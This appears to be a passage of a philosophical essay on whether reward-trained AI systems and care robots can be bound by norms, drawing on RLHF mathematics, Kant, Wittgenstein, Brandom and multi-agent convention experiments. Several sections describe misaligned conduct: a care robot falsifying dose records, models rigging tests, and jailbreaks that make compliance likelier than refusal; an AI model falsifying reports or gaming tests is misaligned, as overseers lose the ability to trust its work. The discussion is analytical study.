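1. A system is governed by norms only if it treats some boundaries as not tradeable and halts when something threatens them.
2. Reward training combines everything the developers care about, such as accuracy and politeness, into a single number.
3. A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh anything that merely contributes to that number, so every boundary has a price.
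4. The trained system always produces the output that scores highest, so it never truly halts. Stopping is just another option with a score.
5. Systems trained in this way are therefore not governed by norms.

Sarma holds that training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because the reward produces the refusals too. On this account, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse) works by making compliance score higher than refusal.

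### What reward training aims at

We can check the steps about prices and maximising against the standard objective of reward training:

maximise: average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The reference model π_ref is usually the model as it was before reward training. The divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the outputs y that π produces. The number β sets how much reward is needed to justify a given move. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained on reward alone may exploit errors in the model that calculates the reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that developers use the same objective whether the reward comes from human preferences or from checking answers.

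The best possible policy under this objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for output y. Training multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r(y)/β), and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) amounts to rewriting the objective as

β log Z − β × divergence of π from π*

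Z does not depend on the policy π. The divergence between π and π* is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose that the care robot has given a dose late and can either record the true time or falsify it. Before reward training, the two were equally likely. The honest entry earns 5 more units of reward, and β is 1. Then:

odds of falsifying = exp(−5) ≈ 0.0067
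probability of falsifying = 0.0067 / 1.0067 ≈ 0.7%

The forbidden act has become rare, at about one case in 150, but it is still possible. Halving β reduces the rate to about one in 22,000. Developers can also repeat the training, each time using the newly trained model as the reference. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), in the ideal case k rounds of this have the same result as dividing β by k. Two rounds would therefore also give a rate of about one in 22,000, and no finite number of rounds would reduce it to zero.

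The result also depends on the starting odds. If falsifying were 99 times as likely as honesty in some situation before training, the same reward gap would still leave a 40 percent chance of falsifying. A jailbreak might therefore work by creating a situation in which the reference model was very likely to misbehave, without raising the reward for misbehaviour.

Suppose the reward also depends on something that favours falsifying, such as a tidy record of doses given on time. The table compares the ideal policy with one that always takes the highest-scoring option and one that excludes forbidden entries altogether.

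| Extra reward for a tidy record | Ideal policy falsifies | Strict maximiser falsifies | Policy with exclusion falsifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 95% | 100% | 0% |

Sarma is right that a large enough reward can outweigh a boundary protected only by a finite reward. But the claim that the trained system always produces the highest-scoring output is wrong even for the ideal policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a strict maximiser would put all its probability on the best-scoring output, and that language models trained in that direction become repetitive and less fluent. When the divergence term is included, training resembles rational belief updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Korbak and colleagues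 conclude that the method succeeds by approximating this updated distribution, not by maximising reward.

Practical algorithms only approximate the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit divergence penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. The percentages in the table therefore illustrate the objective and do not predict what a real robot would do.

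### What the trained model does when it runs

A more basic problem is that a deployed model usually isn't maximising anything. The reward shaped the model during training, and the robot doesn't need to calculate it when standing at the patient's door.

Sarma draws a very similar distinction to protect human agency. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but we do not spend our days maximising our number of descendants. Sarma argues that evolution produced mechanisms that follow their own logic, including the brain's ability to override an impulse, and that people are therefore not optimisers in the relevant sense. However, the same argument can be made for a trained network. Training selected the weights because they scored well, but the network now runs without using the score. Whether the weights include anything that works as a boundary depends on the particular network,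 and the mathematics of training does not settle it.

For example, gradient descent on a single number produced both versions of the model that chose ships for trading runs, but only the version trained on some contrary examples traded off its charter against profit within the range of prices tested. Sarma could say that a high enough price would have made the other version do the same. People say this about each other too, but few conclude from it that nobody has principles.

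Developers can also add hard constraints. The exclusion in the table's last column, which Korbak and colleagues describe, multiplies the probability of each forbidden output by 0 and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice excluding an output requires extra software that either discards it and draws another or stops the robot.

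Sarma dismisses this as external management, on the grounds that a filter blocks the items on a list, whereas an agent recognises the principle behind them. That is fair to a filter that searches for certain words, but less so to a monitor that is itself a language model and can read the chart. It is also hard to see why being external matters, because Sarma defines the alarm by what it does, not by how it is built. A monitor that detects a falsified entry and stops the robot, however much reward the entry would have earned, seems to do what Sarma requires. Sarma leaves open whether a non-optimising component could qualify in a particular design. A care robot also contains a good deal of software besides the model, so the claimed proof of impossibility does not cover the whole robot.

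The proof still fails even with the regress argument. An alarm that works without inference can also fail, and it can detect only simple things, such as heat. A system has to understand what it reads to notice that an assertion lacks evidence or that a note is about a different patient, and that looks like the kind of processing Sarma wants to keep out of the alarm.

### Human restraint also fails

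Nobody would be governed by norms if that required never breaking them. Sarma accepts that people lapse. Professionals who have to check AI outputs under time pressure stop exercising judgement and start ticking boxes, and may eventually lose the capacity to do otherwise. But Sarma interprets a person's failure to stop as a failure to use a capacity they have, and a language model's as a mathematical necessity.

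Failures alone are not enough to establish that difference. Sarma says that outside observers can establish from a system's characteristic failures that it lacks the capacity, but can never establish that a system has the capacity. However, if a nurse can lapse and still have the capacity, a robot's lapse cannot establish that the robot lacks it.

Comparing how lapses vary with the potential gain would be more informative. In the table, the ideal policy falsifies more often as the benefit grows, which indicates that it trades the boundary for the benefit. A robot that made a false entry once in 150 cases regardless of the benefit would be unreliable, but it would not be trading honesty for anything. People probably lapse in both ways, since they can be careless and they can be bribed. Sarma gives no rate of human failure to compare with the machine's, so the 0.7 percent in the example does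 not distinguish the robot from the nurse.

### Watches and organisms

A robot could have firm boundaries and still have no goals of its own. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant compared a watch with a living thing. One wheel in a watch moves another but does not produce it, and a broken watch does not repair itself. An organism builds and repairs its own parts and is organised around purposes of its own, whereas a watch's purpose comes from the watchmaker.

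A Kantian argument against machine agency applies this distinction to language models. To act is to pursue a goal of one's own. A language model is an artefact whose goals come from the people who make or use it, so it does not act. Nor does it perform speech acts such as promising, warning and informing, since these are actions too. On this view, a robot that prints "the patient slept badly" has not told the nurse anything, although she can learn from the words as she would from a thermometer.

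The argument comes with a useful test: where there is real action, we can distinguish a malfunction from a deliberate wrong. A nurse who sends a visitor to the wrong room may have misremembered the number or lied, but when a watch shows the wrong time, we can only say that it is wrong. Defenders of the argument think language models are like the watch in this respect.

This view is harder to maintain now that developers need the distinction in their own work. A model that fails a coding task because it misunderstood the instructions has a different fault from one that rigs the tests, and developers have to correct them differently. Rigging the tests is flexible, goal-directed behaviour that the developers did not want.

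A Kantian can answer that the goal of passing the tests still came from outside, but so do many human goals. A solicitor who makes an offer on a house for a client has still made an offer, even though she does not want the house herself. She does have other goals that are more clearly her own, such as earning a living. But the most basic goal of any organism, staying alive, results from a selection process that no organism chose. If that goal is still the organism's own, that cannot be because of where it came from. It might be because the organism maintains itself and has something at stake, which is a separate argument.

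Training also makes the distinction between a watch and an organism less clear. A watchmaker decides what each wheel will do, but nobody assigns functions to the parts of a neural network. Those functions develop during training, and researchers have to discover them afterwards. The Kantian can concede that a model finds its own means while denying that it sets its own ends. But if a machine can find its own means without being alive, it is no longer obvious that it would have to be alive to set its own ends.

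### An engineered past

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argue that even if robots had every capacity, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values, they might still not be autonomous, because of how they came to have these capacities. Hakli and Mäkelä grant robots all of this because when a philosopher says that robots lack some capacity, engineers tend to reply that the next generation will have it.

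They rely on a case from Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more to her. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much and fully endorses her new life when she thinks about it. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since the two are now psychologically alike in every relevant respect, the difference must lie in their histories.

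Mele calls a value compelled, roughly, if the agent cannot get rid of it and did not arrange to be in that position. A compelled value need not replace an earlier one, since a devil could create someone with ineradicable values already in place. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position. A robot can learn a great deal for itself, but it needs some objective before it will do anything, including learn. In reward training this objective is the reward function, which Hakli and Mäkelä treat as something the robot values, put there by other people, that it cannot get rid of.

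The obvious reply is that genes and upbringing shape people in much the same way. A baby does not choose to dislike pain or to want its parents, and they praise and scold it long before it can assess what they are teaching. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters, not the fact that something external determined the agent's character. They give the example of a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years he grows uncomfortable with the killing, goes through a crisis and ends up a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine a robot doing this.

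The example does separate upbringing from brainwashing, but the discomfort that leads the son to revise his values presumably draws on something he already cared about. A care robot that had learned to value punctuality might find from its records that waking patients on time was making them ill, and begin to let them sleep. Like the son, it would be correcting one value in the light of another. He could not shed all his values at once, and if autonomy required that, nobody would be autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä also say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent, which makes it harder to exempt the values we owe to evolution.

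It is also doubtful that the reward function is one of the robot's values. It is part of the training procedure, as an owner's policy on treats is part of a dog's training. Training gives the robot a set of learned dispositions, which can differ from those the reward was meant to encourage. Whether the robot can revise them is an empirical question. Many deployed models have fixed weights, so any revision has to come from what they read and store, and it may be shallow.

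The comparison with Beth is stronger when we consider how training changes a model. A parent who explains why lying is wrong leaves the child some room to disagree. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also gives reasons, but when developers train a network on such a document, the algorithm adjusts the weights whether or not the model would have found the reasons convincing. The model is taught what a good upbringing might teach, but by a method closer to the brainwashers'. Fischer and Ravizza require that people take responsibility for the mechanism they act on, so on their view much would depend on whether the model could later assess what training had given it.

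Even if the argument from history succeeds, it does not show that robots fail to respond to reasons. After the brainwashing, Beth still rewrites a paragraph because the argument in it is weak, and would leave it alone if the argument were sound. That weakness is her motivating reason, even though the dean is to blame for how much she cares about it. Hakli and Mäkelä's conclusion is about autonomy and responsibility, and a robot could lack both and still let a patient sleep because she is tired.

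### Tracking human reasons instead

A machine may not need reasons of its own, as long as it responds properly to ours. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) develop this idea in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, in response to the debate on autonomous weapons. They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which requires a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the agent's own. They treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and require a system that responds to human reasons and that some human can own.

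Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first requirement tracking. The system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and also to the relevant facts. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that people know something only if they would have believed differently had the facts been different. They illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A care robot that let patients sleep whenever it detected the night nurse's handwriting would have the same defect.

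The second requirement, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose that the robot's developers know it often misreads handwriting but assume that the nurses will check, while the nurses accept responsibility for the patients but believe that the robot reads perfectly. No single person meets both parts of the condition, even though everyone means well and somebody knows each relevant fact.

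Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require the reasons to be good ones. A commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and is culpable because of that control. The reasons may also come from designers or lawmakers rather than the person operating the machine. The standard varies with the setting, and they suggest that a robot in healthcare should respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop.

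This leaves it unclear what the machine should track when people are mistaken about their reasons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, notes that later work on the theory often refers to tracking intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. He argues that the machine should track normative reasons instead. An addict has motivating reasons for taking a drug, but his failure to respond to the normative reasons against it shows a lack of control. The theory of control over machines can draw support from theories of responsibility only if both are about the same kind of reason.

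The difference matters when the nurse makes a mistake. Suppose the day nurse misreads the chart and tells the robot to wake the patient at seven for a drug that is not due until noon. A robot that tracks the nurse's intention wakes the patient, while one that tracks the normative reasons lets the patient sleep and queries the instruction. The second robot is more useful, but it is less obviously under the nurse's control, and it has to work out for itself what the facts count in favour of. This is most of what the reasons view requires of an agent, so the claim that the robot has no reasons of its own needs another basis, such as the fact that the nurse is the one responsible.

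Tracking alone cannot settle whose control a robot is under. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they apply equally to everyone. If the patient's need for sleep is a reason for the nurse, it is just as much a reason for the developer, so the robot's response to it does not show which of them is in control. Veluwenkamp considers three responses. Supporters of the theory of meaningful human control could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would put them at odds with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they would lose the support of the theories of responsibility. Or they could let tracing alone determine who is responsible, which he finds most plausible.

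The theory then relies heavily on tracing but does not say exactly what it involves. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the theory leaves open whether the responsible person must understand the system's inner workings or only how it typically behaves. Requiring the former would be too demanding for a language model, because nobody yet fully understands its inner workings.

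Kozlovski also points to cases where the reasons, once weighed, do not favour a single option. If the patient's sleep and a punctual dose are evenly balanced, the robot can track every relevant reason perfectly and still need a default setting or a random draw to determine what it does. If the care home chose that setting knowing what it was for, the decision was still a human one. If nobody thought about it, a person may be responsible for leaving it to chance, but the robot's waiting until eight rather than going in at seven does not reflect anybody's reasons.

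## Norms made by social practice, and whether they can bind a machine

Sarma thinks that no finite list of rules can replace a norm. An older philosophical argument implies that even a single clear rule does not settle what anyone should do. If so, the norms of nursing cannot be contained in a program, a set of trained weights, or a nurse's head. Many philosophers conclude that norms exist only where people hold one another to them. Whether norms can bind a care robot would then depend partly on its place among those people.

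### The regress of rules

Suppose a care home gives its robot the rule "Let patients sleep after a bad night". To apply it, the robot needs a definition of a bad night, so the manager adds that a bad night is one with less than five hours of sleep. The robot then needs a third rule for whether dozing counts as sleep, and that rule will contain words that need a fourth to define them. If following a rule always required another rule for applying it, nobody could follow any rule.

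Ludwig Wittgenstein developed this problem in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a pupil who has learned to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8. After 1000, the pupil writes 1004 and 1008 and insists that this is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain what "the same way" means, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. If a rule guided us only through an interpretation, "every course of action can be made to accord with the rule", as Wittgenstein wrote in a passage that *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes. He concluded that people must be able to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what they do. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) notes that he therefore connected rules with custom, training and agreement.

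The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned the problem into a sceptical argument in 1982, though many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein would have accepted it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models. Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

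x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are below 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

All your past sums fit both functions, so nothing in your record shows that 125, rather than 5, agrees with what you meant. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 = 125 but questions what made your word "plus" stand for addition.

You might reply that you were always disposed to answer 125. Barman and colleagues point out that the sceptic can again ask what shows that you were disposed to add rather than to quadd. Also, someone who regularly forgets to carry the one is disposed to give wrong answers. We can use that disposition to predict what they will say, but not to determine what they should say. If the rule were whatever they regularly do, their regular mistakes would be correct.

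The same goes for the robot. Suppose it has let forty tired patients sleep. Its record fits the rule "let tired patients sleep", but it also fits "let tired patients sleep until the ward has 57 patients, and then wake them at five". If the robot starts waking people at five when the 57th patient arrives, we cannot tell from the record whether it has broken the first rule or followed the second. Examining the robot's mechanism does not settle this either because, as Kripke observed, any machine can malfunction, and what counts as a malfunction depends on what its designers intended.

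Barman and colleagues also report tests of models trained to add numbers up to a certain length. The models were nearly perfect up to that length, but their accuracy collapsed beyond it. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, but none eliminated the collapse. The models evidently had not learned a general procedure for addition. But Kripke's argument does not depend on such failures, because even a model that added correctly at every length anyone tried would have given only a finite number of answers.

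Kripke answered that an extension of a rule is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. If a pupil counting in twos writes 1004 after 1000, the teacher objects, and if the pupil keeps giving such answers, people stop treating the pupil as someone who can count in twos. Barman and colleagues think this separates speakers from models, because a model under test faces only a benchmark, which is an unchanging record of judgements about fixed cases. That is true of a laboratory test but less true of a ward, where nurses correct the robot every day.

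### Brandom's answer

The community's record is finite too, so adding more people does not by itself explain correctness. Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who built on Sellars's idea of the space of reasons, tried to explain what else a community contributes. He rejected two simple accounts of norms, as Sambrotta (2026) explains in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. "Regulism" holds that following a norm means consulting an explicit rule, which starts the regress. "Regularism" holds that a norm is just a regular pattern of behaviour, which removes the distinction between what people do and what they ought to do.

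Brandom began instead with how people treat one another's behaviour. In one of his examples, members of a community may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from the right tree, and the others beat anyone who enters without one. They may have no words for this rule, but by beating intruders they treat entering without a leaf as incorrect, not just as something they don't do themselves.

A critic can say that the beatings are only another regularity. Brandom replied that people can also assess the beatings, for instance by objecting when someone beats a visitor who had a leaf. The penalty might also be the loss of a right, such as the right to attend a festival, and we cannot describe that penalty without mentioning another norm. Brandom accepted that he was explaining norms only by other norms. His account stops the regress, because people can treat a move as wrong without first stating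 a rule, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped to explain norms without relying on other norms.

He explained assertion in the same way:

1. By making a claim, a speaker undertakes a commitment to defend it.
2. Hearers normally treat the speaker as entitled to the claim, and may rely on it themselves.
3. The speaker is also committed to whatever follows from the claim, including consequences the speaker has not noticed.
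4. Some claims are incompatible, so that a commitment to one removes the entitlement to the other.
5. A speaker who faces a well-founded challenge must justify the claim or withdraw it.
6. Each participant keeps score of everyone's commitments and entitlements, including their own.

What follows from a claim depends on what else is true. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad repeats Brandom's example that "It's red" suggests a raspberry is ripe but a blackberry is unripe. People who disagree about which berry it is will therefore score the same remark differently. Nobody keeps the official score, so a claim that everyone accepts can still turn out to be one that nobody was entitled to make.

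### Scoring a claim about a drug

Suppose a nurse asks the care robot's language model whether ibuprofen is safe for a patient with a headache, and the model answers that it is. The nurse objects that the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The model replies that the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, and withdraws its answer. The scores then run as follows:

| Move | Nurse's score for the model | Nurse's score for herself | Model's score, if it keeps one |
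|---|---|---|---|
| The model states that ibuprofen is safe for the patient | Committed to the claim and entitled to it by default | Entitled to rely on the claim | The model is committed and entitled, and the nurse may rely on the claim |
| The nurse objects that the patient takes warfarin | Still committed, but no longer entitled | Committed to the objection, and entitled to it because of the chart | The nurse is entitled to her objection, and the model has lost its entitlement |
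| The model withdraws and warns of bleeding | No longer committed to the claim, but committed and entitled to the warning | Entitled to pass on the warning | The same changes as in the nurse's score |

The wording of the first answer also affects the score. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies Brandom's account to models that make stronger claims than their evidence supports. If the model had written that ibuprofen was completely safe for anyone, it would have claimed far more than it could defend, and the nurse might have repeated the claim to patients the model had never assessed.

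Everyone agrees that the nurse keeps score, but they disagree about whether the model really undertakes the commitments she records for it, and whether the last column contains anything. Sambrotta holds that it is empty. On this view, the model only simulates asserting and withdrawing a claim, and the nurse engages in a kind of make-believe when she treats its text as a colleague's claim.

Muhammad looked for evidence in a conversation with Claude Sonnet in November 2025. Asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, the model favoured regulation over a ban, partly because such companions can give "genuine comfort". Muhammad then asked it to suppose that long-term studies had shown that they worsen users' mental health. The model acknowledged that this would contradict its claim and make a ban easier to defend, but it never withdrew the claim. Muhammad concludes that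 it talked about revising its commitments more than it revised them. But this was one short conversation, and the studies were invented. A person asked to suppose something might also answer hypothetically.

The ibuprofen case allows better tests. If the nurse objects that the patient is left-handed, a system that keeps score should stand by its claim. If it has withdrawn the claim and had already put ibuprofen on the evening schedule, it should take the drug off without being asked, because the schedule depended on that claim. A system that apologised to the nurse but left the schedule unchanged would have said it was withdrawing the claim without acting on the withdrawal.

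### Judged by a norm, subject to it, or helping to make it

A machine could stand in three relations to a norm:

- People can judge it by the norm, as they judge a clock by the correct time.
- It can be subject to the norm, so that the norm binds it and breaking the norm is its own mistake. A trainee nurse is subject to the rules about doses.
- It can help to make and enforce the norm, as a senior nurse does who corrects trainees and argues for changing a rule.

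A machine can help enforce a norm without being subject to it, as a speed camera does with the speed limit. The camera only supplies evidence, whereas a senior nurse who reprimands a trainee can be wrong to do so, and the trainee can object.

Even severe critics accept that people can judge a model's output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* that the text has no meaning, but that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from it. On their view, a nurse who calls the answer about ibuprofen false must be judging a claim she has read into the text.

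Whether a norm can bind a model is more controversial. Enzo Fenoglio argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that commitment requires a position in a practice where participants assess one another, can challenge and sanction each other, and bear the consequences. He says that when a person converses with a language model, only the human decides what is correct, only people are accountable, and the output has no standing until a person takes it up. He holds that making models more capable would not change this, and that no behaviour could show that a model has the required position.

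Some of these features also apply to people. A nurse's letter has no standing in the conversation either if nobody reads it. People may not be the only ones who assess what is correct, since a model can flag a nurse's dosing error. Fenoglio would say that the flag counts only if a person accepts it, but the same is often true of a trainee's objection. His strongest point is that people bear the consequences when a model is wrong. This is true of present institutions, but he leaves open whether future ones could give artificial systems a normative position. If they can, capability may matter after all, because people usually decide whom to admit to a practice partly by what the newcomer can do.

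Sambrotta objects that models are not trained the way children learn to speak. Children learn among people who treat them as having committed themselves and expect them to respond to correction, whereas developers adjust a model until it reproduces statistical patterns, so the only norms it masters concern which words follow which. This contrast is too sharp, because a model that predicts pharmacists' writing well has to distinguish claims that exclude one another from claims that don't. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) even explores Brandom's theory of meaning as a framework for understanding these systems. Sambrotta's case is stronger when it rests on the model's status, because nobody takes the model to have promised, claimed or owed anything during training.

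Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that much of this disagreement depends on the theory of meaning one starts from. A theory that requires a speaker to have certain communicative intentions excludes language models, while one that looks at the social role of an utterance may count them as speakers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, similarly trace disputes about the models to older disagreements about language and cognition. Leighton proposes starting with what most theories share. If you ask a model about Paris and then explain that you meant Paris, Texas, it corrects itself and the conversation continues. Leighton counts this as real participation in language and calls it norm-sensitivity.

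Leighton denies, however, that models have norm-responsibility, the capacity to recognise oneself as bound by a norm and to own one's commitments. If someone corrects a model and then starts a new conversation, the model may repeat the mistake. Leighton argues that saved memories do not solve this, because a system can retrieve an old claim without treating it as its own. To be responsible, it would have to recognise its earlier reasoning as its own, let that reasoning constrain what it does later, and defend, revise or retract it when a conflict arises.

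Much of this is testable, which makes it a more useful standard than Fenoglio's. But Leighton also says that better training will not make a norm-sensitive system norm-responsible, because the difference is conceptual. That does not follow, since the difference between a novice and a qualified nurse is also conceptual, and novices become qualified nurses through training. Elsewhere, Leighton limits the argument to current systems, which is easier to defend.

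Brandl and Esken (2017), in *The problem of understanding social norms*, set a different requirement. They concluded that there was no evidence that robots were social agents in the strong sense that involves understanding social norms. They drew on John Searle's theory of institutional facts, on which a piece of paper is money only because people collectively accept it as money, and on Michael Tomasello's work on how people form intentions together. To meet this standard, a robot that keeps quiet in the corridor at night would also have to understand that quiet is required because "we" on this ward accept the rule. Their conclusion predates today's language models, which can explain all of this fluently, but explaining how money works does not amount to joining others in accepting something as money.

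Machines may also influence norms that do not bind them. Redaelli, in *Artificial Intelligence and Quasi-Normativity*, calls the influence of predictions and recommendations on people quasi-normative, because it becomes binding only when people approve of it after reflection. Prenatal ultrasound, for example, turned pregnancy into a series of choices by detecting disorders before birth, so that even declining a scan became a decision. Yet nobody thinks the scanner is subject to the norms of parenthood. Similarly, if a care robot recommended waking patients at seven every day, the staff might start to consider eight late.

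Language models can exert this pull on a large scale because people ask them to judge conduct. According to *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, about 1.9 percent of messages to ChatGPT concern personal advice and interpersonal decisions. Redaelli's condition of reflective approval seems too optimistic here, since people often adopt a standard without noticing. Still, giving advice that changes a norm is different from having a recognised say in it. *Robot Rulez!?* treats the recognition of robots as co-authors of social practices as a problem that social robotics would force on us. It also warns that robots could make loose practices too rigid.

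### Conventions among language models

Groups of models can also form conventions among themselves. The best-known experiment, reported in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), had groups of language models play a naming game. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a version in which software repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses one of ten names. Both agents gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five interactions and is not told that it belongs to a group.

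If m is the chance of a match, then:

expected points = 100m − 50(1 − m) = 150m − 50

Agents who choose at random match one time in ten and lose 35 points per round on average. Once they all use the same name, they gain 100. The formula does not depend on which name they use, so any of the ten would work equally well.

The groups reliably settled on a single name, which differed from run to run. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no preference for them, and these collective biases differed between models. Andrea Baronchelli overstated the result in a statement from City St George's, *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, by saying that AI now negotiates and sometimes disagrees over shared behaviours, "just like us". The agents could only pick a name and see what their partner picked, so they had no means of negotiating.

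Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have learned about such games from their training data. The original team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that a model that recognises a game may still follow its instructions, and that memory alone can hardly explain collective biases that differ between models. Both sides may be partly right. Familiarity with such games could explain why the agents try to match, while the history of their interactions helps determine which name they settle on.

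Later studies varied the groups:

- Size: Flint and colleagues, in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), let agents choose between two words. As the groups grew, their collective preference became stronger, until every group that agreed chose the same word. According to Anagnou and Salge, this threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. For the large groups, the researchers used simulated agents with probabilities taken from real models.
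- Speed and stability: in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), groups that agreed did so between two and 28 times faster than the simple programmed agents of the classical naming game. After 24 agents had settled on a convention, six committed agents who never switched overturned it within 162 interactions.
- Mixed groups: *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports games between models from seven families. The stronger model's choice generally took over, apparently because larger models stick more firmly to the majority of what they remember.

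No agent in these games needs to want the group to agree. The agents in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), for example, earn points for matching their partner but get no reward for consensus across the group. A convention can therefore emerge even if no agent represents it as something that "we" do. Brandl and Esken's standard seems to require that agents represent it this way.

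### From convention to norm

Anagnou and Salge think that definitions based on human psychology could miss norms that arise among machines in other ways. They propose three tests that look only at behaviour:

1. Do the members of the group come to behave alike?
2. Does the behaviour disappear when they can no longer affect what is at stake for one another, unless it was socially maintained earlier?
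3. Do similar groups sometimes settle on different behaviour?

The second test excludes animals that drink at the same water hole because it is the only one. The third excludes competitions that force everyone towards the same outcome. Trading firms, for example, react to one another's speed, but in every such market they end up seeking the fastest connection technology allows.

The names in the original experiment are norms by these tests, though Anagnou and Salge say the collective biases make the third result weak. The convention fails the third test above the threshold Flint and colleagues found, because every group that reaches agreement chooses the same word. The same behaviour could then be a norm in a group of twenty but not in one of twenty thousand. Anagnou and Salge accept this, but it suggests that their third test measures how arbitrary the result is more than whether the agents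 hold one another to it. People can hold one another to a rule against murder even if they would always have settled on that rule.

The naming game falls short of Brandom's standard for another reason. When one agent departs from the established name, both partners lose 50 points. Because the agent who kept to the convention loses as much as the one who broke it, the penalty cannot mark either choice as a mistake. After a mismatch, an agent can only reconsider its own choice. Six committed agents easily overturned a convention, which fits this point, but the evidence is weak because a committed quarter of the group is also the critical mass for human conventions.

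Other experiments let agents punish individual offenders. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose in each round whether to join a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the group with sanctions could spend tokens to reward or punish one another, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. According to *PAVE* (2026), models trained to reason chose the group without sanctions and exploited it, while GPT-4o joined the group with sanctions and cooperated. Both choices make sense as responses to incentives, since agents who punish others use up their own tokens and the benefits go to the whole group.

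Anagnou and Salge describe a 2024 game in which agents could punish both cheats and those who failed to punish cheats. When the researchers told agents to be very bold and vengeful, almost everyone cheated in two of the ten runs, and the cheats punished the agents who tried to stop them. The researchers thought that punishing cheats had come to look like a disruption of order. This is closer to a norm that agents hold one another to, though a terrible one, because the agents were penalising particular conduct. But much of their vengefulness came from the instructions.

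Pricing algorithms are an example without such instructions. In a simulated market that Anagnou and Salge also discuss, learning algorithms kept prices above the competitive level and answered price cuts with temporary price wars. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings. These algorithms punish deviations, as the people at the hut do when they beat an intruder. But none of them can object that a rival started a price war without cause, so the punishments themselves are not open to assessment. Agents that use language could raise such objections, but Anagnou and Salge warn that a language model may apologise after a sanction and promise to change without changing its behaviour.

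Fenoglio would deny that any of these conventions is a norm yet, because their status still depends on human oversight and evaluation. But human conventions became norms without approval from outside the group. Machине conventions would need human approval only if machines could not assess one another's conduct, and whether they can is the question at issue.

A better experiment would give agents a way to treat a move as wrong. Suppose that several care robots have come to keep left in the corridors, and one starts keeping right. If the others only swerve, they have a convention and are adapting to a change in the traffic. If they report the offender even when it is not in their way, they have begun to treat the convention as a standard. The offender might explain that it kept right to let a stretcher past. Robots that accepted this excuse, and objected when one of them reported the offender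 anyway, would be assessing their own enforcement as well as the original conduct, as Brandom's account requires. Robots that went on reporting every departure from the left would be closer to speed cameras, which record violations without considering excuses.

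## Answering for what one does

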